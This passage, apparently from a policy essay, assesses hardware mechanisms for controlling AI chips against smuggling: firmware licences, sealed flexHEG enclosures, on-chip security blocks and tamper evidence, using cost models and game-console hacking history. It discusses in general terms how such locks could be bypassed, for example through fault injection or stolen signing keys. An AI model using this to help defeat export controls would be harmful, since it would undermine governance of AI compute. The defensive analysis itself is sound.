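Chipmakers also have less financial incentive than console makers to prevent misuse. Console makers lose money to piracy, but a chipmaker still receives the full price of a chip that someone later smuggles. Petrie warns that chipmakers may want to develop licensing cheaply and disturb their customers as little as possible, so he recommends independent testing and having a regulator, rather than the manufacturer, decide who gets a licence. Governments could strengthen chipmakers' incentive by allowing them to sell licensed chips to customers who could not otherwise buy them. CNAS similarly proposes promising chipmakers access to export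 markets if they add specified security features.

### What it costs to unlock 10,000 chips

The cost model for consumer bypasses also applies to AI chips. An attack pays when *N* × (*r* × *T* − *c*) > *F*.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose each unlocked chip earns a smuggler $20,000 after paying for the chip itself (*r* × *T*). Unlocking it costs $5,000 (*c*), and developing the method costs $5 million (*F*). Each chip then returns $15,000, so the break-even number is:

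*N* = $5,000,000 ÷ ($20,000 − $5,000) = about 334 chips

For a smuggler with 10,000 chips, the development cost is $500 per chip. The attack is therefore profitable as long as unlocking each chip costs less than $19,500.

| Change | Break-even | Result for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 334 chips | $145 million profit |
| Development costs ten times as much | 3,334 chips | $100 million profit |
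| The bypass lasts half as long | 1,000 chips | $45 million profit |
| Unlocking each chip costs four times as much | Never | $5 million loss |

The large smuggler would lose less than a third of its profit if the method were ten times as expensive to develop, but all of it if each chip were four times as expensive to unlock. At this scale, the cost per chip can deter an attack, but the development cost hardly does. Development cost matters more to a smuggler with 300 chips, who loses money in the original example but would not if someone else published the method or sold it cheaply.

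No recorded attack on consumer devices cost close to $19,500 a device. The attack on AMD's firmware TPM took two to three hours per machine. At that rate, unlocking 2,048 chips would take one person two to three years of full-time work, or a team of 30 about a month. Having to repeat an attack on each device is therefore a weak barrier unless the attack needs scarce equipment or often fails.

There is already some evidence that people will modify AI hardware on an industrial scale. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites reports from November 2023 of assembly lines converting consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. The conversions required taking apart and rebuilding many expensive devices, though they did not involve defeating an operating licence.

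An attack that often destroys chips would be much more expensive. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each chip costs $30,000 and one in three attempts ruins the chip. To get two working chips, the smuggler pays $15,000 for three attempts and loses a $30,000 chip. The attack then costs $22,500 per working chip, so it never pays.

These calculations apply to a smuggler who wants a profit. A government that wants the chips for military research might value each one at far more than $20,000, so unlocking each chip would have to cost more to deter it.

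### CNAS's three settings

CNAS distinguishes three settings according to how much attackers will spend and whether they mind getting caught. Different consumer cases are relevant to each.

| Setting | The attacker | Closest consumer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little and is very keen to avoid discovery | Most phone owners never unlock the bootloader |
| Covertly adversarial | Spends substantial sums but still wants to avoid discovery | Cheats hide from anti-cheat software, and forgers can use leaked Android keys sparingly |
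| Openly adversarial | Spends very large sums and does not care about discovery | Offline owners modify the Xbox 360 and Switch |

The evidence is most encouraging for the minimally adversarial setting. Few Wii owners seem to have used a bypass, although the console was easy to hack. A company with contracts and a reputation to protect may be even less inclined to tamper with its chips, but it could also gain much more from doing so. Volkswagen was an established company, yet it was covertly adversarial in the emissions scandal, which Petrie and Aarne (2025) cite in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Dozens of employees helped modify cars so that they would wrongly pass official tests.

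In the covertly adversarial setting, a defender can gain a lot from making tampering visible, even without preventing it. EA benefits in a similar way from the signs players leave when they bypass secure boot. Detection helps less in an openly adversarial setting, where the defender needs a chip to stop working or be very expensive to unlock.

Smuggling can move chips from one setting to another. The shell company in CNAS's example acted covertly while the chips were in Malaysia, because it needed to fool inspectors. Once the chips were in China, the new owner may not have cared who knew. A mechanism adequate for a supervised data centre may therefore fail once the chips leave it.

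CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers the technical work leading firms would need to do to close the gaps in current chips. CNAS considers adequate hardware security, especially against physical tampering, the main challenge. The estimate excludes replacing the chips already in use, which Ansari, citing the full CNAS report, says would take another four years. For a design built into new chips, Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate one to four years to add it to all leading chips and 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total.

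Commercial deadlines can interfere with such plans, as when Microsoft launched the Xbox One before its protection against fault injection was ready. CNAS proposes introducing protection in stages, starting with firmware licences for chips going to places with a high risk of smuggling. Later chips would show evidence of tampering, and eventually chips would resist tampering well enough to reduce the need for inspections.

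### Licences through a firmware update

Petrie designed the simplest licence he could, so that chips already on sale might support it. It works in four steps.

1. The regulator signs a licence that contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor.
2. After secure boot, the chip checks the signature and its own identity number. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
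3. The chip permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last just under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second. He estimated in 2024 that developers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, with deployment possible within a year. Nvidia's documentation suggested that the H100 already had the necessary features: signed firmware, protection against returning to older firmware versions, and memory that is hard to alter.

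This protection against older firmware addresses a problem that Microsoft had with the first Xbox, whose owners kept reinstalling old signed programs. But it works only after the chip has recorded the new minimum version, so an owner can keep using a flawed signed release by never installing a later one. Chips already sold are harder to cover because their owners must first install the licensing firmware. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases, but neither incentive would persuade a smuggler.

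Recording used licences may also be difficult. Petrie thinks that a chip's permanent fuses might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If a chip had 100 and used one for each licence, each licence would have to cover at least 18 days for the fuses to last five years. Turning off the chip loses the rest of its current licence, so frequent restarts would use up the fuses sooner. Longer licences would help honest owners but would also let a stolen chip run for longer.

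Petrie acknowledges that the design is vulnerable to physical attacks, but expects them to be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The history of game consoles gives reason to doubt this. Petrie and Aarne say the most common attack is fault injection during the signature check, which Xbox 360 owners could repeat with cheap equipment. AI chips may have better protection against such faults, but if they lack the necessary circuits, a firmware update cannot add them.

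### FlexHEG enclosures

Petrie and colleagues propose a more secure system called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a small guarantee processor, which monitors the data going in and out of the chip. The guarantee processor could sign a statement that a model used less than a certain amount of computation without revealing other details. It could also enforce rules, such as requiring a licence for large training runs.

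The enclosure protects the guarantee processor from the owner. Its walls might contain a mesh of fine conductors whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. Other sensors could detect radiation, lasers or sudden changes in voltage or temperature. If any of these detected an attack, the system would erase its secret keys and could disable the chip permanently, for example by applying a destructive voltage.

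None of the consoles or phones in the consumer record had this kind of physical response. Gaasedelen could try millions of start-ups on the Xbox One without penalty. With a flexHEG, an attacker might lose an expensive chip after one mistake, which would greatly increase the cost of developing and repeating an attack.

False alarms could also cause an honest owner to lose a chip. If each chip had one false alarm every 100 years on average, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about two a week. The damage might be repairable if the alarm only erased a key, but not if it permanently destroyed the chip. Sensors also need power while a chip is in transit or switched off, so the enclosure may require a battery.

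Sealed enclosures also make repairs difficult, because staff could not open one to replace a part without triggering its defences. During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, more than eight a day, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips in larger enclosures, but an attacker who opened one would gain access to several chips at once.

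The enclosure must also let out heat. An Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts, but much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power chips. Openings for air or liquid might give an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne propose filling the air openings with a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path, or keeping the cooling liquid in a sealed loop. Both would need testing on real AI hardware.

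Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they say early versions may have to be less secure and use simpler rules. In the companion report, Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably get through the best existing enclosures. They find it difficult to estimate the cost per device, which matters most against a large smuggler.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* instead proposes thousands of small security blocks, each controlling an essential part of the chip, such as a circuit that routes data. Each block generates its own nonce and needs a signed licence for that nonce. If the licence runs out, the block stops its part of the chip from working. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to get past all these blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

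This would make fault injection much harder than it was on the Xbox One, where two successful faults were enough. Suppose an attacker has a method that works on any one block 99% of the time. If the results are independent, the chance that it works on 1,000 blocks together is:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.000043, or about 1 in 23,000

An attacker would have much better odds if they could defeat the blocks one at a time and keep each result. A design flaw shared by every block would also improve the odds, so the paper recommends mixing several designs, including some that don't depend on random numbers or public-key cryptography.

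The main design needs about 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in a chip the size of an H100. The blocks contain only a public key for checking licences, so an owner who read their contents would find no secret key for signing new ones.

However, anyone who stole the regulator's private key could make licences for every chip that accepts it. The public key is part of the circuit and cannot be changed after manufacture, so the theft would resemble the leak of Sony's PlayStation 3 signing key. To limit the damage, the paper suggests requiring several organisations to approve each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that the theft of one key would not unlock every chip.

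This proposal best fits the lesson of the cost model, because each chip stays difficult to unlock even after an attacker understands the design. But it requires new chips and their designers' cooperation. Faulty blocks could also stop honest customers' chips from working. Each new licence also requires a chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which operators of isolated data centres may not want to allow.

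### Leaving evidence for inspectors

A tamper-evident chip has to let an inspector recognise quickly and cheaply that someone has attacked it, but it does not have to stop the attack. CNAS thinks this could be enough where occasional inspections are possible. Such a system could use seals and cameras like those that protect nuclear materials, and data centres usually have cameras already.

Seals can fail too, and people apparently found ways to defeat some from the Cold War. But Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to do this to a large share of the chips in a data centre without anyone noticing. Random sampling helps explain why. If a fraction *q* of the chips show signs of tampering and inspectors examine *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is approximately:

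*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Share of chips with signs of tampering | Chips examined | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 96% |
| 1% | 30 | 26% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |

An attacker who needs thousands of chips is therefore much easier to catch than one who needs only a few. The calculation assumes inspectors choose freely from all the chips and always recognise tampering. If they recognised it only half the time, the 96% in the first row would fall to 79%. A company might also claim it had lost the altered chips or sent them for repair, so inspectors would need an accurate inventory.

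Consumer devices provide little direct evidence about physical inspection because their makers rarely get to inspect them. Bans are the closest equivalent, but they work only on devices that go online. Inspection gives an AI regulator a real advantage, but only while the chips are somewhere its inspectors can go. It cannot stop smuggled chips from running in another country.

If inspectors cannot reach a chip, the defender needs a tamper response that disables it or a licence that the owner cannot bypass. Tamper evidence is therefore more useful for monitoring a known data centre than for controlling a stolen chip.

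### Are bank security modules a better precedent?

Banks have long protected valuable cryptographic keys with hardware security modules, which are sealed devices that use the keys in calculations without revealing them. Some erase the keys if someone opens the case. In some respects these modules resemble a flexHEG more than a games console does, because their makers designed them to withstand physical attacks by people with much to gain.

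Petrie and Aarne report that in April 2025 only four devices on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such modules. IBM and Private Machines sold them, and nobody had publicly broken one. However, researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM module, the 4758, through its software, without having to defeat the enclosure. Even a strong enclosure may therefore not protect a key if the software inside exposes it.

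The absence of public breaks is encouraging, but it is limited evidence for the same reasons as the Xbox One's long record. IBM and Private Machines publish little about how their physical protections work, which makes independent testing harder. Certification is only partly reassuring, because products with the ROCA flaw had passed tests under an earlier version of the same standard.

Erasing keys in response to tampering may protect an AI chip less well than a bank's module. A thief who opens the module wants the keys, so erasing them defeats the attack, whereas a smuggler wants to use the chip, which could still work if someone replaced the missing keys or bypassed the check for them. Designers could make the chip depend on a secret that it loses during tampering, such as a key that decrypts its firmware. But Petrie and Aarne point out that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak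 the decrypted firmware, and attackers might then use it on all their chips.

A bank generally wants its security module to work, but an importer of restricted chips may want the protection to fail. Consoles are therefore the better precedent for an owner determined to defeat a maker's rules, though security modules are the better precedent for a sealed enclosure. No common device combines a sealed enclosure and such an owner with the heat and performance requirements of an AI chip.

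### Objections from engineering

Ansari's 2026 paper gives the most detailed engineering criticism of these proposals. It rates 20 mechanisms for readiness and finds a mismatch between what governments can use now and what a treaty would need. Physical inspections and export controls are already available, and location checks based on delay are close to ready. On-chip meters, flexHEGs and hardware off-switches still require research, and Ansari cites an earlier assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms.

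The proponents' earlier papers answer parts of this criticism. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use. This is some progress, but measuring power from outside a chip does not demonstrate a secure enclosure or a lock that works against the owner. Petrie and Aarne also propose a development programme that could lead to deployment in two to four years if the system is easy to add to existing hardware. If it isn't, chip designers would have to build it into later models.

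Ansari says that nobody has addressed how much a guarantee processor would slow a chip by handling all its data. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take about 3% of its computing power, while encrypting everything that passes to and from its memory would take about 11%. Protecting the links therefore seems practical, but these estimates do not measure the delay in a real cluster, so Ansari's question remains partly open.

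Ansari doubts that a security block of 40,000 transistors has enough room for protection against voltage faults and for methods that prevent secrets from leaking through power use. The first concern is reasonable, but the second applies less to the main design, because checking a signature needs only a public key. Space alone also seems unlikely to rule the design out, since 10,000 blocks would use 1.5% of an H100's transistors even if extra protection tripled the size of each one. It is harder to tell on paper whether designers could fit them in without slowing the chip.

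Ansari also warns that countries that import chips may refuse hardware that lets the United States turn off their data centres, a political problem that better engineering cannot solve. Petrie and colleagues suggest publishing the designs for inspection and requiring several governments to approve any change to the rules. This might reassure some buyers, but nobody has worked out in detail how it would work.

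The two sides largely agree on how much security is needed. Ansari argues that a bypass should cost commercial attackers more than obeying the rules, and that tampering by a state should leave evidence. Petrie and Aarne want to ensure that cheating isn't worthwhile for most actors, without promising absolute security. The two sides disagree more about how close the technology is.

Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to edit or probe thousands of chips individually. The claim is plausible for work inside the silicon, but the paper gives no cost per chip. A state could also try to insert a weakness at the factory that affects every chip produced there. The attacks on consoles became cheaper as people found simpler ways to repeat them, so a cost estimate based on the first successful attack could be much too high. CNAS has proposed a public prize for finding flaws in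 the security hardware of current AI chips. Such a contest would be more informative if it also measured how much time and equipment each chip required after the first, and how many chips the attackers destroyed.
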